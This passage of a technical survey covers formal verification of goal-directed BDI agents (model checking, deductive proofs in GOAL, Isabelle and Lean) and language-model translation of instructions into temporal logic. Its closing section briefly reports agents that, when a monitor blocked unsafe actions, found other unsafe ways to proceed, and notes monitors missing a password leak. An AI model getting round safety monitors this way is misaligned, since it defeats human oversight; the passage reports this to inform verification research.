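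The method has exposed a gap in CAN itself. The language discards an intention that cannot continue, whether it has succeeded or failed, so there is no way to tell afterwards which happened. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) therefore gave each task a status of pending, active, success or failure. For a drone with five plans for retrieving an object, they verified that a completed task always ends up marked as a success and a blocked one as a failure. The final model had only 44 states, although BigraphER also had to build many internal ones.

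Later versions add probabilities. *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that has to wrap products before they get too warm, with cheap wrapping that sometimes breaks. The order in which the robot worked on its tasks affected its chance of success much more than which plan it chose for each task did. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* leaves such choices open so that the model checker can search for the strategy most likely to succeed. *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* explicitly models changes in the agent's surroundings, because most earlier methods covered only some of the environments an agent might meet.

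**LISA to PRISM.** Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, simplified the agent language. Their Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) is based on Jason but represents goals as beliefs that can trigger plans. LISA also handles all new events in each cycle, whereas Jason picks one, so the model needs no record of pending events.

The designer gives the probability of each observation and each action outcome, and a translator turns the program into PRISM code in a fraction of a second. If no two plans have the same triggering condition, the model contains only random events. Otherwise, it also contains the agent's choices between plans.

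The example is a boat that hunts for mines and may have to stop in rough seas or go back to areas it has missed. The model without choices had 157,072 states, and the one with choices had 270,268. PRISM built each model in about 38 seconds, then took about two seconds to calculate the lowest probability of completing the mission within 100 steps, which was roughly 64% in both cases. The accuracy of that figure depends on the designer's estimates of the weather and the equipment.

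LISA's model was about six times as large as the largest vGOAL model, but PRISM built it more than 600 times faster. The computers differed, and the states do not contain the same information, but much of the difference in speed probably comes from the method. vGOAL's translator works out the agent's decisions state by state, while LISA's translates only the program text, and PRISM then generates the states and stores them in compressed form. LISA achieves this partly by dropping the distinction between goals and beliefs. The rescue property could still refer to a plan for freeing the person, because the model records how far each plan has progressed, but not to a goal for which the agent has no plan yet.

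Speed also determines whether an agent can use a model checker during its mission. Izzo and colleagues suggest that the boat could query its own model and choose the plan most likely to succeed. Stringer and colleagues want robots to repair their plans when an action stops working, for instance when a wheel wears out. They assume that a robot generally needs to be verified again after its plans change. Repeating the verification would be impractical for a robot in a collapsed building if it took over an hour, as some of AJPF's satellite checks did.

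### Testing by simulation

When a system has too many states to check, developers can run its program many times in a simulator. This can reveal faults but cannot prove their absence. Developers often have to rewrite the agents for the simulator, so the version they test is not the one they deploy. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues avoid this in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) by connecting the BDI framework JaKtA to the Alchemist simulator. The agent's code is the same in simulation and deployment, and only the software that supplies time, random numbers, observations and messages changes.

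They tested 17 drones, of which one flew in a circle and the other 16 had to stay in formation around it. Each agent repeatedly senses, deliberates and acts, and the simulator can handle this cycle in three ways:

| What happens as one uninterrupted step | Result at one cycle per second |
|---|---|
| A full cycle of every drone | formation holds |
| A full cycle of one drone | formation holds if the drones keep a regular rhythm |
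| One phase of one drone's cycle | formation breaks up |

The last version is the most realistic, because real drones run independently and their information can go out of date while they deliberate. It showed that the drones needed to run at two cycles per second. The problem did not appear in simulations that treated whole cycles as single steps. When Baiardi and colleagues ran the same code as parallel processes on a desktop computer, the errors resembled those in the most detailed simulation, but they did not test the code on real drones.

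Model checking can miss the same kind of fault. To limit the number of states, Dennis and colleagues assumed that their satellites reason instantly and that new information arrives only when a satellite acts. AJPF checked every combination of the inputs it was given at those moments, but it could not find an error caused by a thruster breaking while a satellite was still deciding what to do.

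## Proving properties of goal-directed programs

A model checker can confirm that a robot reaches the end of a corridor nine squares long, but checking one length at a time can never cover every length. Deductive verification can prove the result for all lengths because it derives it from the program's text by rules of logic. For example, a proof that the robot always gets from one square to the next can be used to prove that it reaches the end of any finite corridor.

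GOAL has a proof system of this kind. Its agents consist of a belief base, a goal base and a set of conditional actions. De Boer and colleagues took the idea for the language from UNITY, an earlier formalism for parallel programs. They point out that the number of possible traces grows exponentially with program size, whereas their proofs only require reasoning about a program's individual actions.

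### Before and after an action

The basic statement is a Hoare triple, `{φ} a {ψ}`, which means that if φ is true before the agent attempts action a, then ψ is true afterwards. Both conditions concern the agent's beliefs (`B`) and goals (`G`). If the agent cannot perform the action, nothing changes, so ψ must already be true.

The programmer supplies *effect axioms*, which describe what an action changes, and *frame axioms*, which describe what it leaves alone. Suppose the search robot is on square 7 and the person is on square 9:

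```
Effect   {B at7}      go8   {B at8}
Effect   {B at8}      go9   {B found}
Frame    {¬B found}   go8   {¬B found}
```

These triples mention only beliefs. Triples about goals follow from GOAL's own rules, chiefly this one:

`{G φ} a {B φ ∨ G φ}`

After an ordinary action, an agent that had the goal φ either believes it has achieved φ or still has the goal. This rule expresses GOAL's default of blind commitment. The rule has to exclude actions that drop goals, but de Boer and colleagues exclude only `drop(φ)`. This exclusion is too narrow, because dropping `at1` also removes the goal `found ∧ at1`.

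### From single actions to a goal

Three temporal operators connect these triples to whole traces:

- **`φ unless ψ`**: once φ is true, it stays true until ψ is true, or for ever. This holds exactly when every conditional action b of the program satisfies `{φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}`.
- **`φ ensures ψ`**: in addition, ψ does come true. To prove this, it is enough to show also that at least one action satisfies `{φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}`.
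- **`φ ↦ ψ`** ("φ leads to ψ"): a chain of "ensures" steps runs from φ to ψ. If the chain forks, each branch must lead to ψ.

If `φ unless false` holds, φ stays true once it becomes true. If φ is also true at the start, it is an *invariant*. One would prove that a robot never believes its battery is flat by showing that the absence of this belief is an invariant.

### A two-step proof

Let the robot's program have two conditional actions:

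```
b1   B at7 ∧ G found → do(go8)
b2   B at8 ∧ G found → do(go9)
```

The property to prove is `B at7 ∧ G found ↦ B found`. It takes two steps, and each step requires a look at both actions:

| Step | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| `B at7 ∧ G found` ensures `B at8 ∧ G found` | achieves the step | does nothing |
| `B at8 ∧ G found` ensures `B found` | does nothing | achieves the step |

The proof that b1 achieves the step from 7 to 8 starts with the effect axiom, which gives `B at8`. By the rule for goals, the robot now either believes `found` or still has it as a goal. It did not believe `found` before, since a GOAL agent never has a goal it believes it has achieved, and by the frame axiom it does not believe `found` now. So it still has `found` as a goal. The step from 8 to 9 follows directly from the effect axiom for `go9`.

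The "does nothing" entries rely on the invariant that the robot never believes it is on two squares at once. The condition of b2 is therefore false on square 7, so GOAL skips the action. Joining the two steps proves that the robot eventually believes it has found the person.

The proof also needs *fair scheduling*. Without it, the scheduler could pick b2 forever while the robot stands on square 7, and the robot would never move. De Boer and colleagues exclude such traces by requiring that every action be scheduled infinitely often.

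However, the proof depends mostly on the effect axioms. The axiom for `go9` assumes that the person is on square 9, that the way is clear and that the sensor works. If rubble blocks the way, the axiom is false and the theorem guarantees nothing. The battery does not appear in the proof, so the proof is the same whether the robot starts with six units of charge or starts with two and runs flat on square 9.

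Each extra square in the corridor adds one conditional action and one step. GOAL's logic is propositional and cannot express a claim about corridors of every length, so proving one requires an induction outside the logic.

### The shopping agent

De Boer and colleagues apply their method to an agent that buys two books online, one by Dennett and one by Bratman. With shorter names, and with b standing for either book, its program is:

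```
B (home ∨ cart_page) ∧ G bought(b)      → do(goto_shop)
B shop ∧ ¬B in_cart(b) ∧ G bought(b)    → do(search(b))
B page(b) ∧ G bought(b)                 → do(put_in_cart(b))
B in_cart(b) ∧ G bought(b)              → do(pay)
```

The agent can pay only on the page that shows its cart. The theorem is that if an agent starts on its user's home page with an empty cart and the goal of buying both books, it will eventually believe it has bought them.

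The proof has seven "ensures" steps. The agent goes to the shop, finds one of the books, puts it in the cart and returns to the shop, perhaps after paying. It then finds the other book, puts that in the cart and pays. Because the agent may look for either book first, the proof splits into two cases after the second step. The proof assumes fair scheduling, that a search always finds the book, that no action undoes a purchase, and that only paying takes a book out of the cart.

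De Boer and colleagues work out the first step and leave the rest to the reader, but the last step fails for the program as printed. Suppose the agent is on the cart page with both books in the cart. It can pay, but the first line of the program also allows it to go back to the shop. There it can't search, because both books are already in the cart, and it can't pay, because it has left the cart page and no line takes it back. The agent then stays in the shop forever without paying. Every action still gets its turn, so the trace is fair and the theorem is false.

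Adding `¬B in_cart(b)` to the first line repairs the program, since the agent then leaves the cart page only to fetch a book it still lacks. A model checker would have found the fault easily, because there are at most 45 combinations to check. There are five web pages, and each of the two books is either still to be found, in the cart or bought.

### Checking the proofs by machine

A proof assistant guards against such gaps. A person builds the proof with some automatic help, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. Jensen rebuilt GOAL's logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* (Jensen, 2021) covers propositional logic, belief and goal bases, and the rules for formulas with `B` and `G`. *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) adds actions, fair traces, Hoare triples and the temporal operators.

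Jensen used Isabelle to check that the rules are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements. He also checked the two theorems that reduce "unless" and "ensures" to triples about single actions, and that `φ ↦ ψ` implies that whenever φ is true, ψ eventually follows. He did not formalise completeness, the converse claim that the rules for triples can prove every true triple. De Boer and colleagues prove completeness on paper, assuming that the programmer's axioms about beliefs are complete.

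The formal version differs from the original in places. Jensen's rule for the persistence of goals excludes every drop action, which closes the gap described above. Jensen also stores a finite list of goals and works out their consequences when needed, whereas the original goal base is infinite because it includes each goal's unachieved consequences.

This affects what happens when an agent drops a goal. Suppose a robot has adopted the single goal `found ∧ at1`, believes neither part, and then drops `at1`. In the original, `found` remains because it has its own entry in the goal base. In Jensen's version, `found` is a goal only because it follows from the conjunction, so it is lost too, and the robot stops looking for the person.

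Jensen also requires a proof that the programmer's axioms are compatible. If the programmer wrote both `{B at7} go8 {B at8}` and, by mistake, `{B at7} go8 {¬B at8}`, no action could satisfy both, and any claim about what `go8` does on square 7 could be proved. The user must therefore prove that at least one way of updating beliefs satisfies all the triples.

In the worked example, an agent has to fetch a block. It goes to a room, moves next to a block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts it down. The proof is a chain of five steps, one per action. Only one action makes sense in each state, which makes the proof easier. The general framework takes about 2,400 lines of Isabelle code, and the example takes another 1,100. Jensen calls such proofs tedious and notes that Isabelle's automation needs further work to suit them.

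The 2022 version handles a single agent with propositional beliefs. Only the agent's own actions can change those beliefs, so a search robot could not learn by radio that a human crew had found the person. Bulling and Hindriks outlined an extension to communicating agents in 2009, which Jensen hopes to integrate. Jensen had also described how to translate GOAL code into the logic, but did not formalise that translation in Isabelle, so if it contains an error, a correct proof might not apply to the original code.

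### Proofs about code that runs

Mendez and Kampik try to close this gap between code and proof in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025). They write programs in Soda, a language that translates into Scala for execution and partly into the proof assistant Lean. Their example is a market in which agents buy and sell items through a trusted mediator.

One proof shows that changing an item in a list does not change the list's length. This result is used to show that a transaction neither creates nor destroys items. The proof is by induction. An empty list stays empty. For a longer list, the change affects either the first element, which leaves the length alone, or the rest of the list, which is shorter and so keeps its length by the induction hypothesis. The result therefore holds for lists of every length.

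Even this took substantial effort. The simplest definition of a list's length works well for the proof but crashes on a list of 10,000 elements, so Mendez and Kampik wrote a faster definition for execution and proved that the two agree. The finished program handled about 4,000 transactions per second in the larger tests.

The theorem is far from a proof that an agent reaches its goal, because a faulty market that set every price to zero would also preserve the length of its lists. The Lean proofs do not cover the Java libraries the program uses, including the one the agents use to communicate. Mendez and Kampik leave the agents' reasoning loops for later work.

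### Checking one history at a time

Mendez and Brännström (2026), in *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, use Soda more modestly, to check a recorded history against a set of rules without proving anything about programs. The user lists the states, actions and rules in a text file. Each rule is one of twelve types, such as a condition that *inhibits* an action or an action that *causes* a result. A chain of small functions splits the history into single transitions, pairs each transition with each rule and reports which pairs fail.

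For the search robot, one rule could be that low charge inhibits entering the bottom row. A record of the robot driving straight from square 4 to square 7 with three units of charge would violate this rule, but a record of it recharging first would not. Some rules are stricter than their names suggest, such as a *default*, which allows no exceptions. If the default is that the charge is not low, any record in which the charge runs low before the final state violates it.

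The check always ends because the history and the rules are finite, and its running time is proportional to the number of rules times the length of the history. Mendez and Brännström prove these facts in prose, not in Lean. The method neither plans nor generates histories, so a pass means only that the one history checked obeyed the rules.

### Human effort and strength of result

A model checker such as AJPF runs without human help, and if a property is false, it produces a counterexample showing why. Someone who cannot finish a proof in Isabelle has to work out whether the property is false or the proof needs another idea.

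A proof can cover more than a model checker, which examines one particular program. Jensen's result about the block-fetching agent depends only on the triples, so it holds for any way of updating beliefs that satisfies them. But the agent has only five propositions, so a model checker could explore it exhaustively with far less human work. The extra effort of a proof makes more sense for claims with infinitely many cases, like the one about lists, or for systems such as vGOAL's warehouse robots, whose state space grows steeply with each extra delivery.

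The balance may shift as AI systems take over more of the proving. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes Lean 4 as the focal point of current AI-driven proof methods, partly because language models can query the state of an unfinished proof directly. Such methods could spare people the steps Jensen found tedious, but people would still have to make sure that the effect and frame axioms fit the real robot, which no proof assistant can check.

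## Translating natural language into formal goals

FRET and the specification patterns avoid many misunderstandings by making the engineer write in a fixed form. Most people would rather instruct a robot in ordinary language, and researchers now use language models to translate these instructions into formulas. But one sentence can have several meanings, each with its own formula.

### One instruction, three formulas

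Take "search every room, and return to the charger if the battery is low". Let each square of the grid be a room. `searched` is true once the robot has searched all of them, `new` is true when the robot is in a room for the first time, and `low` again means a charge below five. Here are three formulas that the sentence could mean:

```
Later      F searched  ∧  G (low → F at1)
Directly   F searched  ∧  G (low → X (¬new U at1))
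Excused    (F searched ∨ F low)  ∧  G (low → F at1)
```

Under *Later*, the robot must visit the charger at some time after its charge becomes low. Under *Directly*, it also must not search another room on the way. Under *Excused*, the robot need not finish the search once its battery is low.

Suppose the robot is on square 4 with three units of charge and still has to search squares 7, 8 and 9. It takes one of these routes and then stays where the route ends:

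| Route from square 4 | Later | Directly | Excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, 8, 9, 6, 3, 2, 1 | true | true | true |
| 7, 4, 1, 4, 7, 8, 9, 6, 3, 2, 1 | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | false | true |
| 1, 4, 7, 8, 9 | false | false | false |

The last route satisfied the earlier goal of finding the person without running flat. It fails here because the robot reaches square 9 with four units, which counts as low, and never goes back.

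The words also have to match something in the robot's program, and a formula with the right structure can still be wrong if they are matched incorrectly. "Low" could mean below five units or below two, and the robot may count a room as searched when it has only looked through the door.

### Logical structure and grounding

*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps. *Lifting* replaces each phrase that describes a fact or action with a placeholder, which gives "prop1, and prop2 if prop3". *Translation* turns this into a formula such as `F prop1 ∧ G (prop3 → F prop2)`. *Grounding* matches the placeholders to the system's own symbols, here `searched`, `at1` and `low`.

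An early system, *NL2LTL* (Fuggitti and Chakraborti, 2023), is a Python package that uses language models to match instructions to a set of ready-made patterns, which users can extend. Another, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), lets the model write any formula and shows which phrase each part came from, so that the user can correct one part at a time. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", nl2spec produced `G (a → X X b)`, but the writer had meant `G (a → (b ∨ X b))`. Five experts, asked for sentences that would be hard to translate, supplied 36. nl2spec translated 16 correctly at first and 31 after corrections, while NL2LTL translated one correctly.

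Later systems mostly prompt large language models or train smaller ones. In *NL2TL*, for example, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas and trained a model on lifted versions of them, so that it could learn logical structure without the vocabulary of any one domain.

GinSign adds the grounding step. It needs a list of the system's predicates and constants, with each constant's type. For "deliver the bookbag to shipping", a small language model called BERT first picks the predicate `deliver` from the list. For each of the predicate's slots, the program then keeps only constants of the right type, and BERT chooses one of them. In this example it chooses `backpack` and `loading_dock`. Because the list is part of the input, the same model can work with a new system without retraining.

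English and colleagues tested GinSign on VLTL-Bench, a dataset with three domains. They compared it with Lang2LTL, which grounds a phrase by finding the stored symbol whose numerical representation is most similar. Both systems got the logical structure right every time. These are the percentages of formulas that were still correct with the symbols filled in:

| Domain | Constants to choose from | Lang2LTL | GinSign |
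|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 175 | 73.6 | 98.3 |
| Search and rescue | 44 | 59.0 | 93.4 |
| Warehouse | 82 | 38.8 | 95.0 |

The warehouse texts are hard to translate because they often use different words from the system's symbols. On structure alone, NL2TL scored 95% to 99%, and NL2LTL with GPT-4.1 scored 42% to 44%.

GinSign performs worse in domains it has not seen in training. Its accuracy in choosing constants was still at least 94%, but its F1 score, which counts both missed and false matches, fell to between 61% and 73%. GinSign also assumes that the list of symbols is complete and fixed. GPT-4o was better than GinSign at choosing constants for search and rescue, even when GinSign had seen that domain in training.

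### Instructions for a team

"Every robot can find the person" is ambiguous in a way that LTL cannot express. In the earlier example where two robots must pull a slab from opposite sides, it could mean either of these ATL formulas:

```
⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F found  ∧  ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ F found      each robot alone     false
⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ F found                      both together        true
```

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first dataset for translating English into ATL and ATL*. Two experts wrote its 1,100 requirements and their formulas. Many of the sentences are deliberately hard to parse, such as one in which a drone can guarantee that it will return to base "and the rover can too". Where "every" has two possible readings, a translation counts as correct only if it gives both. Somebody still has to choose between them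 before a model checker can give a useful answer.

Aruta and colleagues trained small open models on 765 of the examples and tested them on 218 others. They compared them with larger commercial models that saw only a few examples in the prompt:

| Model | Correct without training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | not trained |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | not trained |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 46% | 84% |
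| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 82% |

With so few test items, the difference between 86% and 84% could easily be due to chance. A company that wants to keep its requirements confidential can therefore run a small model on its own computers without losing much accuracy.

### Three ways to measure success

Those percentages depend heavily on which model judges the answers. Aruta and colleagues first compared each answer with the reference text, then passed those that didn't match to a language model for judgement. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 86% of GPT-5.4's answers, but GPT-5.4 accepted only 63% of its own. Llama's judgements matched those of human experts most often, agreeing on 82% of an audit sample that deliberately contained many disputed cases. GPT-5.4 was often too strict about names, for example rejecting `patient_discharged` where the reference had `discharged`.

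A person can see that the two names mean the same thing, but a model checker whose model contains only `discharged` cannot use the formula until somebody matches the names. A lenient judge can therefore give full marks to a formula that is not yet grounded.

Exact text match is the strictest measure. It counts `G ¬flat ∧ F found` as wrong if the reference is the equivalent `F found ∧ G ¬flat`. Without examples to follow, GPT-5.4 matched the reference text in only 21% of its answers, though the judge considered 69% correct.

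**Logical equivalence** does not depend on such differences. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a way to test it for LTLf. The algorithm converts both formulas to automata and combines them into one that accepts exactly the traces on which one formula is true and the other false. If the combined automaton accepts no traces, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, it provides a trace on which they differ. Aruta and colleagues did not use formal equivalence because their answers had no fixed set of symbols and the test takes a lot of computation for ATL*.

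Requiring equivalence can also be stricter than necessary. `G (low → F at1)` and `G (low → F ¬low)` are not equivalent, but they agree on every trace if the robot can only recharge on square 1. They differ if a human crew can bring a fresh battery. The algorithm can therefore compare formulas only on traces that are possible in a given environment.

**Agreement on traces** is easier to test, since a program only has to evaluate both formulas on a sample. But a small sample can miss a difference. For example, *Later* and *Directly* agree on three of the four routes above.

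Scores depend as much on the test sentences as on the measure. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses rules to generate English sentences from formulas, such as "φ₁ holds until φ₂ holds", and then adds paraphrases. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) instead takes 15 requirements from an existing collection. Sentences built from formulas are usually easier to turn back into formulas, so a system that scores near 100% on one benchmark is not necessarily better than one that scores 44% on another.

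### Deciding when not to translate

A parser can reject a badly formed formula but cannot detect when a well-formed one states the wrong goal. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. If the robot's owner meant *Directly* and the translator produced *Excused*, a synthesis tool can generate a strategy that provably satisfies *Excused* but sends the robot home with three rooms unsearched.

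Conformal prediction is a statistical method for limiting such errors. Suppose a translator has 99 test instructions with known correct formulas, and a program scores how doubtful each correct formula looks. The method sets the 90th lowest score as the threshold and, for a new instruction, keeps every candidate formula that scores no higher. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the other 99, its correct formula is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being kept. This holds even if the program scores formulas poorly, but the method may then keep many candidates.

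*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such sets to build a formula one symbol at a time. If several symbols remain possible, the program consults a second language model and then, if necessary, the user. In one test, 99% of the formulas were correct, and the program needed the user's help at about 0.4% of steps. The guarantee assumes that the user always picks the right symbol when it is among the options.

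Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, point out that a robot can execute only one formula, and that a set containing the right one does not limit the risk of executing a wrong one. Their system works with any translator and either accepts its formula or abstains. It averages two measures of doubt:

- **Back-translation**: one language model turns the formula back into English, and another judges how well the result matches the instruction.
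- **Repeated sampling**: the translator tries five times, and doubt is higher the fewer of the resulting formulas are equivalent.

The system then chooses the most lenient threshold that keeps errors within a chosen budget. If a threshold would accept k wrong formulas among n test instructions, the rule is

`(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget`

With 200 instructions and a budget of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong formulas.

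The main tests used GPT-5.2 to translate into signal temporal logic (STL) and a specially trained Llama model to translate into SpaTiaL, a logic that also describes positions in space. The baseline set its threshold by ordinary conformal prediction. With a budget of 10%, these were the percentages of all instructions that led to a wrong formula being used:

| Instructions | Accept everything | Baseline | SCP-NL2TL |
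|---|---|---|---|
| STL, easy | 42.3 | 32.6 | 6.9 |
| STL, medium | 43.4 | 32.9 | 9.7 |
| STL, hard | 55.1 | 37.3 | 9.4 |
| SpaTiaL, hard | 30.9 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

The drawback is that the system often gives no answer. With one threshold for all levels of difficulty, it accepted 35% of the STL formulas and 89% of the SpaTiaL ones. In the LTL tests, where at least half the translations were wrong, it abstained every time.

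The guarantee limits wrong accepted formulas to 10% of all instructions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system accepts formulas for 35% of instructions and reaches that limit, 10 of every 35 accepted formulas are wrong, or about 29%. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of test instructions, so a particular threshold may do worse. A formula counts as wrong if it differs from the benchmark's reference formula, but 114 instructions in the benchmark have conflicting references.

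Like all conformal methods, this one relies on new instructions resembling those used to calibrate it. Wang and colleagues add a filter that rejects unusual instructions before translation. When they set the threshold using medium STL instructions and tested the system on hard ones, the filter reduced the error rate from 12.3% to 7.6%. When they set it using hard instructions and tested on medium ones, the error rate was 15.1% with or without the filter.

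### Checking the meaning with a person

Back-translation can also help a user check a formula, but it may hide the ambiguity that caused the mistake. Both *Later* and *Directly* could be translated back as "search every room, and recharge when the battery is low". Back-translation was a weak automatic check on STL. Given one right and one wrong formula, Wang and colleagues' back-translation score rated the wrong one as more doubtful 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 87% on SpaTiaL. Repeated sampling misses mistakes that the translator makes consistently, and 37.5% of the STL formulas on which all samples agreed were wrong.

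*ClarifySTL* (2026) uses back-translation to choose a question for the user. The system generates several candidate formulas, translates each into English and has a language model look for differences. For the search robot, the question might be "May the robot search another room before it recharges?", which is easier to answer than "Is this formula correct?"

Showing people the formula itself is a poor way to have them check it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of signal temporal logic (STL) constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, and they tended to approve constraints whether or not the constraints were valid.

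Users can judge example traces without reading the notation. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes showing the user the motion each candidate would produce. Two of the routes in the table above can separate the three readings. If the user accepts the route that stops at the charger for good, the meaning is *Excused*. If not, the route that checks square 7 before recharging separates *Later* from *Directly*. An algorithm that finds a distinguishing trace could pick such routes automatically.

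However, these comparisons can only reveal differences between the candidates. If every candidate defines `low` as below two units, no question about *Later* and *Directly* will show that the owner meant below five. A user would have to notice the mistake from the charge shown along a route, or the system would have to ask separately what `low` means.

### Language models that write BDI goals and plans

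A language model can also supply goals and plans to a BDI agent. In ChatBDI, which builds on Jason, the model is an interface between the agent and its human users. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes another system, NatBDI, in which developers write the plan library in restricted English. A language model checks whether a plan's context follows from the agent's beliefs. Using English makes plans easier to read, but it replaces an exact test such as `charge < 5` with a model's judgement of whether "the battery is low" follows from "four units remain".

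*LLM-Assisted Modeling of Semantic Web-Enabled Multi-Agents Systems with AJAN* (2025) presents a program that lets users describe an agent's behaviour in ordinary language. The program outlines the behaviour and then fills in the details, and a separate component links the user's words to the agent's stored data. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) extends the AgentSpeak platform ASTRA with calls to language models, and reports that few people have yet connected the two technologies.

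Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues go further in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025), where an AgentSpeak agent can have a language model write new plans while it runs. This could help the robot that stands beside the rubble with no plan for going round:

```
+!found : charge(C) & C >= 5  <- go(5); go(6); go(9).
```

AgentSpeak(PL) fills these gaps with a conventional planner, whose plans are correct if the actions are described correctly. A language model can plan without that description, but its plans aren't guaranteed to be correct. If it left out the condition on battery charge, for example, the plan would look reasonable but could strand the robot.

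One compromise is to have the language model describe the problem and a conventional solver find the plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) contrasts this with having the model generate the actions directly. The solver's plan is sound only for the problem as the model described it, so a translation error can still make it wrong for the original problem.

The agent then has to follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had language-model agents state what kind of plan they would use, such as a fixed sequence or a hierarchy of subtasks. On three benchmarks, 22% to 45% of runs kept to the declared structure. When a separate program enforced the structure, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. A BDI interpreter similarly enforces commitment by keeping the plan on a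 stack outside the part of the agent that chose it.

### Specifications for language-model agents

Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, propose writing specifications for these agents over a log of events, such as calls to tools and messages to other agents. For example, an agent must not delete a file before it has established that it owns the file:

`¬delete W owns`

They also suggest rules about belief, an idea close to the BDI tradition. An agent should not act on a belief that it cannot derive from what it has observed, or that later evidence has contradicted. Two agents should not commit to a joint plan unless each knows the plan and knows that the other knows it.

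Checking such rules depends on what the log records. If an agent must answer each email it reads, it can read an email, leak a password and then answer without breaking the rule, and a monitor cannot detect the leak from a log that contains only emails read and sent. The same run can also produce different logs. When an agent lends a resource to a helper, the log may record the release before the helper starts or after it finishes, and only one of these orders may satisfy the rule. Checking some conditions, such as whether food is rotten, may require a fallible model.

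*MENTOR* (2026) starts from written manuals. Its specifications contain LTL requirements about particular things, such as one customer's order, and ground each proposition by defining it in terms of a tool call and a test on that call. Each requirement keeps a link to the sentence it came from, so the system can include the original wording when it gives the agent feedback about a violation.

Most of these rules restrict what an agent does while pursuing its goal, so a designer also has to check that the agent finishes its task. In a study described by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.
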